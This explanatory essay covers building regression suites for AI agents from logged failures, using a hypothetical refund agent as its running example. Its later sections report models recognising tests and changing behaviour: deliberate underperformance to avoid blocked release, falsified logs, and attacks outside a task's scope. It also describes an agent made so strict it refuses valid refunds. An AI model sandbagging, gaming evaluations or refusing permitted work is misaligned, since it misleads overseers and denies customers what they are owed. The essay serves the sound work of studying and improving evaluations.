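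These were small incidents with simulated models, and Chawla and Koul wrote the faults, repairs and tests together. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, and the tests detected 51. None of the other 141 changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but 110 of them could not have been detected by any test built from these recordings, mostly because each recording contains only one input.

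Partial replay suits a repair in the software around the model, such as changing the payment tool to refuse late refunds. If the shop changes the agent's instructions or its model, the recorded replies come from the old version, so the new version has to produce its own. *AgentAssay* (2026), a testing framework for agents, similarly lets stored runs of the old version serve as the baseline, which halves the number of new runs, but requires fresh runs of the new version to detect a regression.

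### Reducing the case and removing personal data

The lamp conversation also included a question about delivery to Ireland and a complaint about the packaging. The team removes one piece at a time and runs six trials. If the agent still makes the mistake in any of them, the piece wasn't needed to reproduce it and can stay out. If all six trials pass, the team puts the piece back. This leaves one message, the order record, the policy and the date. A short case is easier to understand and takes less compute to run, but the long version is worth keeping too, in case a later model makes the mistake only after a long conversation.

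Next, the team replaces the customer's name, email address and order number. Chronicle removes secrets and personal data while recording, before it stores anything, which is safer than removing them afterwards. But automatic removal often relies on labelled fields, and people put personal details elsewhere. In an example from Anthropic's course material, a script checks an insurer's software for fields labelled as personal data and finds nothing wrong, although an unlabelled free-text field contains a made-up customer's name and phone number. A customer's message is entirely free text, so someone should read the finished case or, better, write a new message with the same false claim.

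The replacement has to preserve whatever caused the failure. If the team changes the dates, it should move them all by the same amount to keep the gap at 47 days. Then it should repeat the trials, because a detail that looked irrelevant may have mattered.

### Stating the correct behaviour

Anthropic's rule is that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on a case. Suppose one support worker thinks the agent should simply decline the lamp refund, while another thinks it should pass the customer to staff because couriers sometimes record deliveries that haven't happened. The shop has to settle this before it can grade the case. It decides that the agent must not pay the refund, must state the recorded delivery date, and must offer to pass the conversation to staff if the customer disputes the delivery. It also adds this rule to the policy, since the agent can't be expected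 to follow a rule it has never seen.

The expected outcome has to come from the policy, not from what a version of the agent did. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports an experiment in ordinary software in which language models wrote regression tests for past code changes with deliberately added faults. When nobody checked the tests, they enforced 8.4% to 16.9% of the faults as correct behaviour. If a model wrote the lamp test from the transcript alone, the test might likewise require a refund of 64 dollars.

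Language models can still do part of the work. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes a system that turns recorded software activity into tests. Many of its failures came from checks on fields that didn't exist or on values that changed from run to run. Its developers therefore used the model only for interpretation and ordinary code for the steps that had to be exact. They also found that more checks don't necessarily make a regression test better. For example, the lamp grader should ignore a payment's time and number, and accept any wording that gives the right date.

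The finished case looks like this.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Origin | Late refund of 7 May; cause: the agent trusted the customer's date over the record |
| Customer's message | "I'd like my money back for the lamp. It doesn't suit the room, and it only arrived last week." |
| Records | Invented customer who passes the identity check; lamp, 64 dollars, paid by card, delivered 47 days ago; no earlier refund |
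| Policy | Refunds within 30 days of the recorded delivery; staff handle disputed dates |
| Check by code | The payment records contain no refund |
| Check by a model judge | The reply gives the recorded delivery date and offers to pass a dispute to staff |
| Reference solution | A reply by a member of staff that meets both checks |
| Trials | Six, each with fresh records; the agent must pass all six |

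Before adding the case to the suite, the team runs the faulty version on it. A version that fails 40% of the time would pass all six trials only about 5% of the time. The team also has to check why it failed, since the lamp case could also fail because someone forgot to put the invented order in the test database. *ReProAgent* (2026), a system that writes tests from bug reports, accepts a failing test only if the failure matches the report.

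*ExecCritic* (2026), a paper on coding agents that write their own tests, points out that a failure for the right reason doesn't prove that the expected outcome is correct. The team therefore also runs the grader checks described earlier, in which the staff member's reply must pass and an empty reply must fail.

Huang and colleagues automated these checks for AI-generated tests. Over 1,451 rounds of test building, they eliminated 349 candidate tests by running a reference solution and an agent that did nothing. A separate AI reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining tests, most often because an agent could pass by taking a shortcut. The reviewer may have been wrong about some of them, but that many rejections is a good reason to have someone read each new case as well as run it.

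### The refund that should be granted

The lamp case rewards an agent for refusing a refund. If the shop converts only the eight incidents from that group into test cases, an agent that politely declines every refund and offers to involve staff could pass them all. During development, the team keeps the edits that raise the score. Making the agent stricter can raise the score on these cases and can't lower it, so the agent gets stricter with each round.

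Suppose that out of 1,000 refund requests, 900 are valid and 20 are late returns with a false date. The faulty agent wrongly pays 8 of those 20. A developer adds an instruction to decline whenever there is any doubt about the delivery. This stops all 8 wrong payments, so the agent would pass the one-sided suite, but it now also declines 5% of the valid requests, which is 45 customers.

The opposite case uses the same lamp and price, but the customer thinks the lamp arrived "a couple of months ago", while the record shows it arrived 12 days ago. The agent should refund the 64 dollars. An agent that still trusts customers over records will tend to fail both cases, and an agent that has learned to refuse when the dates conflict will tend to fail this one. The team should also add some ordinary valid requests, and set separate minimum pass rates for requests the agent should refund and requests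 it should refuse.

Anthropic's web-search tests for Claude.ai included questions where the model should search, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?" Finding a balance between searching too often and too rarely took many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests. Anthropic published no figures, so the example doesn't show how much the balanced tests improved the model.

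### Widening one case into a family

Even the pair of lamp cases covers only two messages. The team can cover more messages by changing the wording and the facts, and by checking relations that must hold between the results.

The idea of checking relations comes from metamorphic testing, a method proposed in *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) for programs whose correct output is hard to know. One of the paper's examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a large network, where checking that a path is the shortest may be impractical. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the program gives two different distances, the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing which.

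Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this for language software in a method called CheckList. The tester lists the abilities that a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for each:

- Minimum functionality tests are simple cases with known answers, often made from a template such as "I didn't love the food", with other verbs and nouns filled in. Google's tool for rating the sentiment of a text failed 76.4% of one set of these.
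- Invariance tests make a change that should not affect the result. Swapping place names changed the Google tool's rating in 20.8% of cases.
- Directional tests make a change that should push the result a known way. Adding a negative phrase such as "You are lame" made the rating more positive in 34.6% of cases.

The failure rates describe software from 2019, but the test types apply directly to the refund agent.

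| Change to the lamp case | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the message, add a typing error or make the customer angry | Still no refund |
| Change the claimed arrival to yesterday or to two months ago | Still no refund, because the record is the same |
| Change the recorded delivery to 30 days ago, then to 31 | A refund at 30 days and none at 31 |
| In a valid request, change the price paid from 64 to 48 dollars | The refund falls to 48 dollars |
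| Return two 30-dollar items together, then in separate conversations | The same total refund |

Relations also let the team use logged conversations that nobody has graded. The team can take any refund request, change the customer's name and check that the payment stays the same, without first deciding what the payment should have been. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) notes that a single relation can automatically generate new test inputs from any number of existing ones. In *LLMORPH*, Cho and Ruberto (2026) built a tool that does this with 36 relations and applied it to three language models without human-labelled answers.

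An agent that refunds everyone satisfies every invariance test, so some cases still need known answers. Random variation between runs can also look like a violated relation, just as it can look like a regression, so the team should measure how often two runs of an unchanged conversation disagree, and look for changes to the conversation that cause more disagreement than that.

For agents, the comparison should be based on what happened, not on how the agent described it. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) compares the final state of the records after rewording a task, adding irrelevant details or having the user correct themselves midway. Success fell from 155 of 160 runs (96.9%) to 141 of 160 (88.1%). The runs all used the same 20 tasks and an older model, so the size of the drop is a rough estimate.

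Variants can also show whether the team has understood the cause. Huang and colleagues built "sibling tasks", which keep the suspected trigger and change the subject, data or output format. They tested 94 explanations on at least three siblings each. For 20 explanations, the same error recurred in at least two thirds of the siblings. For 26 it recurred in a smaller share, and for 48 it never recurred. Some of those 48 may still be right, because the system made only three attempts at each sibling. An error that occurs in 10% of attempts would be absent from all nine attempts at three siblings 39% of the time. The refund team should likewise try a few variants before it writes the repair, and keep others for testing the repair.

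Logs can also be used to generate new conversations. In *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues used real support conversations from the bank Nubank to configure simulated customers, who then talked to new versions of the bank's agents. Software simulated the tool results, so no test touched a real account. Across four deployed versions, scores in simulated conversations correlated closely with scores in real ones, though four is a small sample for judging a correlation. In a live A/B test, an agent that the team had improved using simulated customers scored 36.69 points higher than its predecessor on a customer recommendation measure. The new agent also handled more kinds of request, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the simulations.

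### How many cases to start with

Anthropic recommends starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Its course material gives the same range but draws the tasks from recent work in general. Neither source cites a study; the advice is based on Anthropic's experience with its own teams and customers, and on the argument that early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough for a small suite to detect.

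The earlier formula for paired comparisons supports that argument. If a change alters the results of 30% of cases, a suite of 50 cases has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 18 points, and a suite of 20 has the same chance of detecting a gain of about 27 points. The formula is only approximate for suites this small. Early repairs can produce gains that large, but most changes to a mature agent don't, and Anthropic itself says that mature agents may need larger and harder suites. The causes of the failures matter as much as the number of cases, since 30 variants of the lamp case wouldn't test the shop's identity checks.

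The evidence is better for also testing beyond past failures. The Microsoft team behind a commercial sentiment tool already added new examples to its benchmarks after fixing bugs, but it still found many unknown bugs in a five-hour CheckList session with Ribeiro and colleagues. In another experiment, 18 people had two hours to test a different language model. Those without help found 2.2 significant bugs on average, those with a list of abilities to test found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. Most of the gain came from the list, which takes little effort to write. For the refund agent, the list might include dates, amounts, identity, orders with several items, and customers who change their minds.

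## What a suite built from failures can and cannot show

A list of abilities helps a team test beyond its past failures, but most of the suite usually still comes from those failures. The argument for using them has three premises that are each only partly true: failures that happened once will happen again, they show what users need, and a test stops them from coming back.

### The three premises

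Whether a failure recurs depends on what the team changes. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had newer models answer 2,000 requests that people had sent to ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, so changing the model removed most of the old failures. The original answers drifted off topic 74 times and Claude Sonnet 4.6's never did, so a suite built from the old failures would have kept testing for drift after it stopped mattering. But some kinds of fault became more common. Sonnet 4.6 gave people more than they wanted 558 times, up from 344 in the original answers. Language models labeled the failures, and three of them were also being tested, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

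Old failures are more likely to return when the team keeps the same model and edits its instructions, because an edit can delete the sentence that fixed a failure. Anthropic gives no figures on how often fixed failures return.

Anthropic's guide also claims that converting user-reported failures into test cases "ensures your suite reflects actual usage". That is too strong, partly because users report only some failures and avoid requests they expect to fail. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) points out that questions collected from a product's users are limited by what those users think it can do. If the refund shop's customers assume the agent can't arrange exchanges, they will phone instead, and the log will never contain a failed exchange.

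The third premise holds only if the test can detect the fault. The lamp case's six trials would very probably catch the old mistake at its original rate, but they would have only a 26% chance of catching it if it returned at a 5% rate. A fault can also return in a form that the case doesn't cover. A pass is therefore good evidence only that a known failure hasn't returned frequently in the same form.

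### Failures that nobody noticed

In their main study, Potts and Sudhof had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 ChatGPT conversations. It judged that 62,557 had gone wrong in some way. Of those, the user gave no clear sign of a problem in 79%, the failure was plainly visible in 12%, and the rest were mixed. A team that looked only for complaints and corrections would miss most of the failures.

Part of the reason is that in 63% of all the conversations the user sent only one message, and so had no chance to object there. In longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%. A second model agreed with 94% of the labels, but two models can make the same mistake. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often check whether an answer works. A suite built from complaints may therefore cover programming well and medical or legal explanations badly.

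A suite built from failures may also favour experienced users. In interviews for *Feedback by Design* (2026), inexperienced users often abandoned a bad conversation because they didn't know they could give feedback.

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refuses 100 customers a month and gives another 100 false information about the returns policy, which they believe. If half of the first group and 2% of the second complain, the log will contain 50 wrongful refusals and two false explanations.

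### A suite aimed at one version

A failure log also reflects the weaknesses of the version in use at the time. Language researchers met this problem when they began collecting failures on purpose. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), writers tried to invent examples that a chosen model would misjudge but another person would get right. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) turned this method into a public platform in *Dynabench*, arguing that models soon beat people on standard benchmarks while still failing on simple examples. In one new round, writers worked against two different models to keep the data from fitting one model's weaknesses too closely.

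Bowman and Dahl objected that a new model could top a benchmark built from failures by making different errors rather than fewer. Suppose the incumbent and the candidate each fail 100 of the same 1,000 refund requests, with 50 failures in common, so they are equally good. On a suite made of the incumbent's 100 failures, the candidate passes 50 and the incumbent passes none. A paired comparison counts 50 wins and no losses, which looks like overwhelming evidence of improvement. The suite omits the 50 requests that only the candidate fails, because the candidate has never served a customer.

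Once the team has repaired the incumbent, the bias reverses in the incumbent's favor. It now passes all 100 cases because developers worked on it until it did. A different model that serves new customers just as well may fail ten of the cases, so the comparison shows ten losses for it and no wins. The team can still use the suite to find those ten faults, but should measure improvement on a random sample of real requests.

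In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned writers either to try to fool a model or simply to write questions. BERT and RoBERTa, two language models of the time, did equally well on an ordinary benchmark, with 73.3% and 73.5% of answers exactly right. On the questions that had fooled BERT, BERT scored 0% and RoBERTa 7.3%. On a random selection of questions by the same writers, including those that hadn't fooled BERT, the scores were 29.6% and 28.6%. Most of the questions that fooled BERT therefore also fooled RoBERTa, but selecting them this way gave RoBERTa a misleading lead. With partial credit for overlapping words, the two models scored about the same on these questions (17.1 for BERT and 16.7 for RoBERTa), so the size of the bias also depends on how answers are graded.

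Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested how the rankings of 18 models change when an algorithm removes the examples that are easy for a chosen model. The rankings varied with the model used as the filter, and nearly every model fell several places when it was the filter itself. On one task, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. With the scores so close together, a few answers could reorder the models.

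Stronger filters also left more examples that human annotators disagreed about. The same could happen in a failure log, since an agent is more likely to be marked as failing where the policy is unclear. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark for models that read images and text, checked for this by running 2,200 candidate questions through four models and manually reviewing the 1,013 that at most half of the models got right. These included 147 questions that no model got right, which may be hard, ambiguous or invalid.

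Developers still select tests this way. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) started with 599 tasks, but leading models scored too high on them to be told apart, so it kept the groups of tasks that were hardest for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A new model may have a small advantage over those three for the reason Bowman and Dahl gave. *APEX-Accounting* also removed 24 tasks where the right response was to refuse or ask for clarification, because there were few of them and they needed a person to be involved. A similar rule would remove the refund shop's disputed-delivery cases.

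*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark, checked for this bias. It kept only harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused, which could make those families look safer than others. It therefore compared 15 models from the five families with three general models from outside them on each of 2,345 questions. The refund shop could similarly include a model that did not contribute to its failure log.

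### The pass rate and the failure rate in use

A low score on a suite built from failures doesn't mean a system often fails. Bowman (2021) notes in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that a model scores zero on a test made entirely of its own errors, however few errors it makes. One could even build a test on which a careful person scores zero, because people disagree about some answers. Kiela and colleagues report that systems with over 90% accuracy on two older datasets couldn't exceed 50% on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI. Neither figure is an estimate of how often those systems would fail in a product.

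The refund suite might contain ten cases about false delivery dates and ten about orders that arrived in two parcels. If one version fails all the date cases and another fails all the parcel cases, both score 50%. But if 2% of real requests involve false dates and 10% involve two-parcel orders, the first version fails on 2% of requests and the second on 10%.

The shop needs a random sample of requests to estimate the failure rate in use. (The next section describes OpenAI's comparison of failure-selected prompts with ordinary traffic.) But a serious failure, such as a payment to the wrong person, belongs in the suite even if it happens only once a year.

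### Fixes that work only on the known cases

A developer who can see every regression case can write a repair that fits them too closely. Suppose the shop has ten known cases in which a customer gives a false delivery date, mostly with phrases such as "last week" or "a few days ago". The developer adds an instruction to check the order record whenever a customer uses such a phrase, and the agent now passes all ten cases.

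A colleague has written ten held-out variants with the same fault. In some, the customer gives a calendar date, says that a neighbour took in the parcel, or quotes an email from the courier. The agent passes four of the ten. If the two sets were equally easy for the repaired agent, all six failures would fall among the held-out variants only about 0.5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference. The 40% pass rate is still a rough estimate, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 74%.

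The team should also run the old version on the held-out variants. If the old version passes three of the ten, the repair has gained only one case, even though the results on the known cases suggest that it solved the problem.

Even three held-out variants would expose a repair this narrow 94% of the time. They couldn't show that a repair is good, because one that works on 80% of variants would pass all three about half of the time. A practical arrangement is to split each family of cases between the developers and the gate:

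1. Someone other than the developer writes ten variants before the repair exists, including some requests that the agent should grant.
2. A random draw sends four to the developers, along with the original incident, and six to the gate.
3. The gate runs each hidden variant once and requires at least five passes. It reports only whether the family passed.
4. If the developers need to see a hidden failure, all six hidden variants move to the open set and the colleague writes six new ones.

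A repair that works 40% of the time would pass this check about 4% of the time, and one that works 95% of the time would pass about 97% of the time. But with 30 such families, a gate that required every family to pass would block about 63% of runs by an agent that handles 95% of each one. The shop therefore also needs the allowances for growing suites discussed below.

Hidden variants written by one colleague tend to involve similar customers, so new incidents with the same cause are a better test. The shop can keep these incidents from the developers until after the next gate run.

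### When the failure log becomes training data

The shop may also use its failure log to train the model. An experiment by Kaushik and colleagues shows why the results can be disappointing. They trained BERT separately on 11,330 questions that had fooled it and on the same number of questions from writers who weren't trying to fool a model. They also added each set to the original training data. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers.

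| Training data | New questions that fool BERT | New ordinary questions | Original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.0 | 32.5 | 73.3 |
| Fooling questions | 34.4 | 47.5 | 34.5 |
| Ordinary questions | 33.6 | 68.6 | 48.6 |
| Original data and fooling questions | 39.9 | 52.6 | 72.2 |
| Original data and ordinary questions | 33.4 | 69.0 | 72.1 |

Training only on failures was hardly better than training on ordinary questions, even on a test made up of failures, and it was much worse on everything else. Adding the failures to the original data preserved performance on the original benchmark. Compared with adding ordinary questions, it scored 6.5 points higher on the fooling questions but 16 points lower on new ordinary ones. RoBERTa gained more on the fooling questions from training on failures alone, about 6 points, but lost about 6 on the ordinary ones. Today's models are much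 larger and teams train them differently, so the exact numbers won't carry over. The experiment still supports mixing failures with ordinary conversations and testing the result on both.

Training also threatens the split between open and hidden cases if an automatic export copies the whole log, hidden cases included, into the training data. The shop should mark each case as open or hidden when it enters the log and exclude the hidden ones from every export. It could also keep a few whole families of cases out of training. Good results on those would suggest that the model has learned to trust records over claims in general, not only when the claim concerns a delivery date.

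### False blocks in a growing suite

Suppose the shop's suite grows to 500 cases, and the agent passes each one 99.9% of the time. It passes all 500 with probability 0.999^500, or about 61%, so a gate that requires every case to pass blocks an unchanged agent in about 39% of runs. If each case must pass three trials, the gate blocks the agent in about 78% of runs. If the agent passes each case only 99% of the time, the gate blocks it in more than 99% of runs, even with one trial per case.

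The table compares this rule with several alternatives. In the last two columns, the new version has a fault that affects one case, but it still passes every other case 99.9% of the time.

| Rule | Blocks an unchanged agent | Blocks a version that always fails one case | Blocks a version that fails one case half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case must pass | 39% | 100% | 70% |
| One retry for each failed case | 0.05% | 100% | 25% |
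| Up to two failures allowed | 1.4% | 9% | 5% |
| 50 critical cases must pass, with up to two failures among the other 450 | 6% | 100% if critical, 12% if not | 53% if critical, 9% if not |
| Ten more trials for each failed case, and a block if at least two fail | Below 0.01% | 100% | 49% |

A single retry nearly eliminates false blocks but hides intermittent faults. Using the retries to measure the failure rate works better. The ten-trial rule catches about twice as many half-broken cases as a single retry, and an unchanged agent needs only about five extra trials per run on average. A payment to the wrong person should count as a failure whatever the retries show, since it already proves that the candidate can make that mistake.

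A limit on the number of failures has a different weakness. It usually accepts a version that has completely broken one case. That may be tolerable if the case is one of 30 similar ones, but not if it is the only test of the identity check. Severity tiers help by applying the strict rule only to the cases that need it. All these figures assume that cases fail independently. Anthropic warns that several trials can fail together because of a shared problem, such as too little memory, and one such problem could cause enough failures to exceed any of these limits.

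The main test suite for Maiorano's marketing agent grew from 59 to 133 tests in four weeks, partly because the team turned failures found by the gate into new tests. The time for a typical run rose from about 4 minutes to 13. The agent completed every task in only 14 of the 38 runs. A rule requiring perfect task success would have blocked 24 of the 36 builds that the gate promoted, and it would have passed the two that the gate rolled back for missing citations.

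Task success also drifted downwards, which Maiorano attributes to harder tests and takes as evidence that the team hadn't overfitted to its suite. The decline doesn't show this, because an agent could be overfitted to the old tests and still do badly on the new ones. Reporting the original 59 tests separately would show whether the agent's performance on them had changed. The new tests also affected the speed condition. In the two runs with 133 tests, 95% of responses arrived within about 14 seconds, close to the 15-second limit. A few more slow tests could make the gate hold an agent that hadn't become slower.

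### Which cases to retire

Retiring half of a 500-case suite lowers the false-block rate by less than half, from 39% to 22%.

Keeping every case doesn't guarantee that the suite will find new faults, either. Boris Beizer, a writer on software testing, called this the pesticide paradox in 1990. A pesticide used repeatedly leaves behind the insects that resist it. Similarly, developers fix the faults their tests find, so the faults that remain are increasingly ones those tests can't find. A pass rate of 99.9% on old failures is therefore weak evidence about new ones.

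Old tests can miss improvements too. According to Anthropic, the code-review company Qodo was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's tests gave the model a single attempt and didn't capture its gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests.

Deleting the cases that always pass makes room in the suite, but it may also make the suite worse at finding faults. Research on ordinary software in the 1990s disagreed about how much worse. Eric Wong and colleagues removed tests that added no code coverage, meaning that they ran no part of the program that other tests didn't already run, and the suites lost little ability to find faults. Gregg Rothermel and colleagues later found severe losses in similar experiments. Two tests can run the same code and still catch different faults. For example, refund requests made 30 and 31 days after delivery look redundant, but an agent that gets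 the deadline wrong by one day fails only one of them.

Maiorano's records give a more recent reason for caution about retiring tests. After the first two runs, the agent cited sources in every answer that needed them for 31 runs in a row, and a team might reasonably have retired the citation tests at that point. In the next three runs, the rate fell to 90%, 86% and 86%, still above the 80% minimum. The suite changed at the same time, so the agent itself may not have become worse, but without the citation tests nobody would have known to check.

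A case that always passes can be run less often instead of being deleted. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes a compact, fixed suite of core tasks and past failures, run whenever the model, the prompts, the document search or the main documents change. The refund shop could run its newest and most serious cases on every edit, and its full archive before changing models, when the return of old faults is harder to predict.

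Some cases do need to be removed. If the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60, a refund for the lamp that arrived 47 days ago becomes correct, and the old case fails agents that issue it. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* describes the same problem in ordinary software. When a test enforces a fault, it fails once someone fixes that fault, and a developer has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong. The lamp case records the 30-day policy behind it, so the shop can find the conflict quickly, retire the case and write a new one for a return at 61 days.

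## Tests a model can recognise, and replaying real conversations instead

The lamp case can be up to date, fairly graded and hidden from the developers, and still give a misleading result if the agent can tell that the customer isn't real. The made-up order numbers might reveal this, and so might invented customers who all write in tidy sentences.

### Identifying a test, saying so and acting on it

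"Evaluation awareness" can mean three things. A model may be able to identify a test when asked. It may mention in its reasoning that it is probably in a test. Or it may act differently because it has recognised the test.

Only the third directly changes a score. A model that recognises a contest problem as a test, and simply solves it, still gets an accurate score. But suppose both versions of the refund agent mishandle 10% of real conversations. The incumbent can't tell tests from real conversations, so it mishandles 10% of the tests too, while the candidate recognises every test and mishandles only 4%. The candidate then scores 6 percentage points better at the gate but is no better for customers. If both versions recognised the tests and became equally careful, the comparison would still be fair, but both could pass a minimum level that neither meets in use.

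Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges, and in some of them the model attacked open-source projects outside the scope of the task. According to OpenAI's safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly believes the environment is simulated, the test overstates the danger. But the institute points out that in earlier incidents other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated, and then acted outside the permitted scope.

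The ideal experiment would run the same conversation twice, with the model believing once that the customer is real and once that it is being tested. Nobody can control a model's beliefs that precisely. In a footnote to a post on this subject, OpenAI describes trying to push a model's internal activity towards "evaluation" or "deployment". The results were mixed, and in some tests a push in either direction removed the bad behaviour. A team can also remove suspected cues, such as the made-up order numbers, and see whether behaviour changes, but this measures only the effect of those cues. The remaining option is to read the model's reasoning and judge whether awareness of the test led to the action, but this can't establish a cause.

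### Metagaming

In the post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Jenny Nitishinskaya of OpenAI argue that even "does the model think this is a test?" is often too precise a question. The models they studied used "training" and "evaluation" almost interchangeably, and their view of which situation they were in could change halfway through.

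"Metagaming" is a broader term from tabletop games, where a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. A model metagames when it reasons about grading, rewards or monitoring that lie outside the scenario. It can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, and its reasoning doesn't have to be correct. For example, a model serving a real customer is metagaming if it follows an instruction because a monitor might catch it disobeying.

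Schoen and Nitishinskaya tracked OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The share of runs in which o3's reasoning recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although o3 wasn't training on them. Metagaming rose on ordinary engineering tests too. The rise also occurred in a test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model increasingly used words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whoever was checking it, so a search for the word "test" would miss much of this.

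The later safety training had uneven effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs and bad behaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming hardly fell (62.1% to 58.3%). In a quiz where a high score would block the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance or similar bad behaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. The log test showed the largest improvement, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya couldn't yet tell whether the model had learned to keep honest logs or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader.

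Metagaming alone therefore doesn't show that a score is wrong. OpenAI's Astra report uses a narrower term, "oversight gaming", for cases where the model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is meant to show. This is close to the third kind of awareness, though OpenAI still has to infer it from the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, found that the model voiced awareness of a test in 50.6% of runs at the highest reasoning effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of bad behaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

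### The five steps of deployment simulation

A company with a product in use can avoid many of these cues by testing on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The method, which OpenAI announced in June 2026, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
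2. Have the candidate write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, and measure how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast for real use.
5. If the company releases the candidate, run the same graders on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

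For the refund shop, this would mean keeping the customer's claim that the lamp "only arrived last week", deleting the old agent's answer and seeing what the candidate does. Most of the sample would be ordinary requests, so the share of bad replies would predict the failure rate in use, unlike the share in a suite built from failures.

The method tests only one reply per conversation. A candidate that declines the lamp refund at first but pays when the customer insists would pass if tested on the customer's first message. The shop would catch the mistake only if the sample included conversations in which a customer had already insisted. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues replayed several turns and saw no meaningful improvement in their estimates.

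Their study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hateful content to false claims about using tools, with GPT-5 as the grader.

### Whether the model can tell

To measure test recognition, Williams and colleagues asked fresh copies of GPT-5.2 to classify the model's earlier conversations as real use or tests. Other monitors read the model's reasoning. The table shows the share of conversations each method flagged.

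| Source | Identified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert deception or sabotage) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for exploiting the grader | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
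| AIME (a mathematics contest) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

With two further benchmarks included, one of questions and one of programming tasks, the range for traditional tests was 98.9–100%. The classifier mostly relied on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every problem in the mathematics contest as a test, but it rarely reasoned about the grading, so the first column alone is little help in judging a gate. A monitor also rated, from 0 to 100, how much metagaming had influenced the model's decisions. The average rating was 0.25 for the contest, 50.5 for the scheming tests and 72.7 for the tests of whether the model would exploit the grader. It was 0.05 for replayed conversations and 0.08 for real ones.

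These results are strong, but they come from an easy case in which GPT-5.2 continued conversations it had written itself. At a real gate, the candidate continues conversations written by the incumbent, and replies it would never have given can be an extra cue that it is being tested.

### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI already tested its models on "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well replay and the challenging prompts predicted changes in disallowed content from one release to the next. In 13 cases the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). For example, GPT-5.1 helped with violent wrongdoing 19.7 times in 100,000 replies, down from 35.2 for GPT-5. Replay predicted a fall, while the failure rate on the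 challenging prompts more than doubled.

Those 13 cases are weaker evidence than the percentages make them look. Nine were retrospective, so the team could already have known the answer. In five cases replay was right and the challenging prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. By McNemar's test, a split that favourable would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But three of the five were about extremism, where no model had failed any of the challenging prompts, so those prompts predicted no change. A suite that every model passes has a real weakness, but this comparison counts it three times. Without those three cases the split is two to none, which is too small to show that replay predicts better.

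Replaying real conversations can also estimate how often a behaviour will occur after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that across 60 forecasts, predicted and real rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

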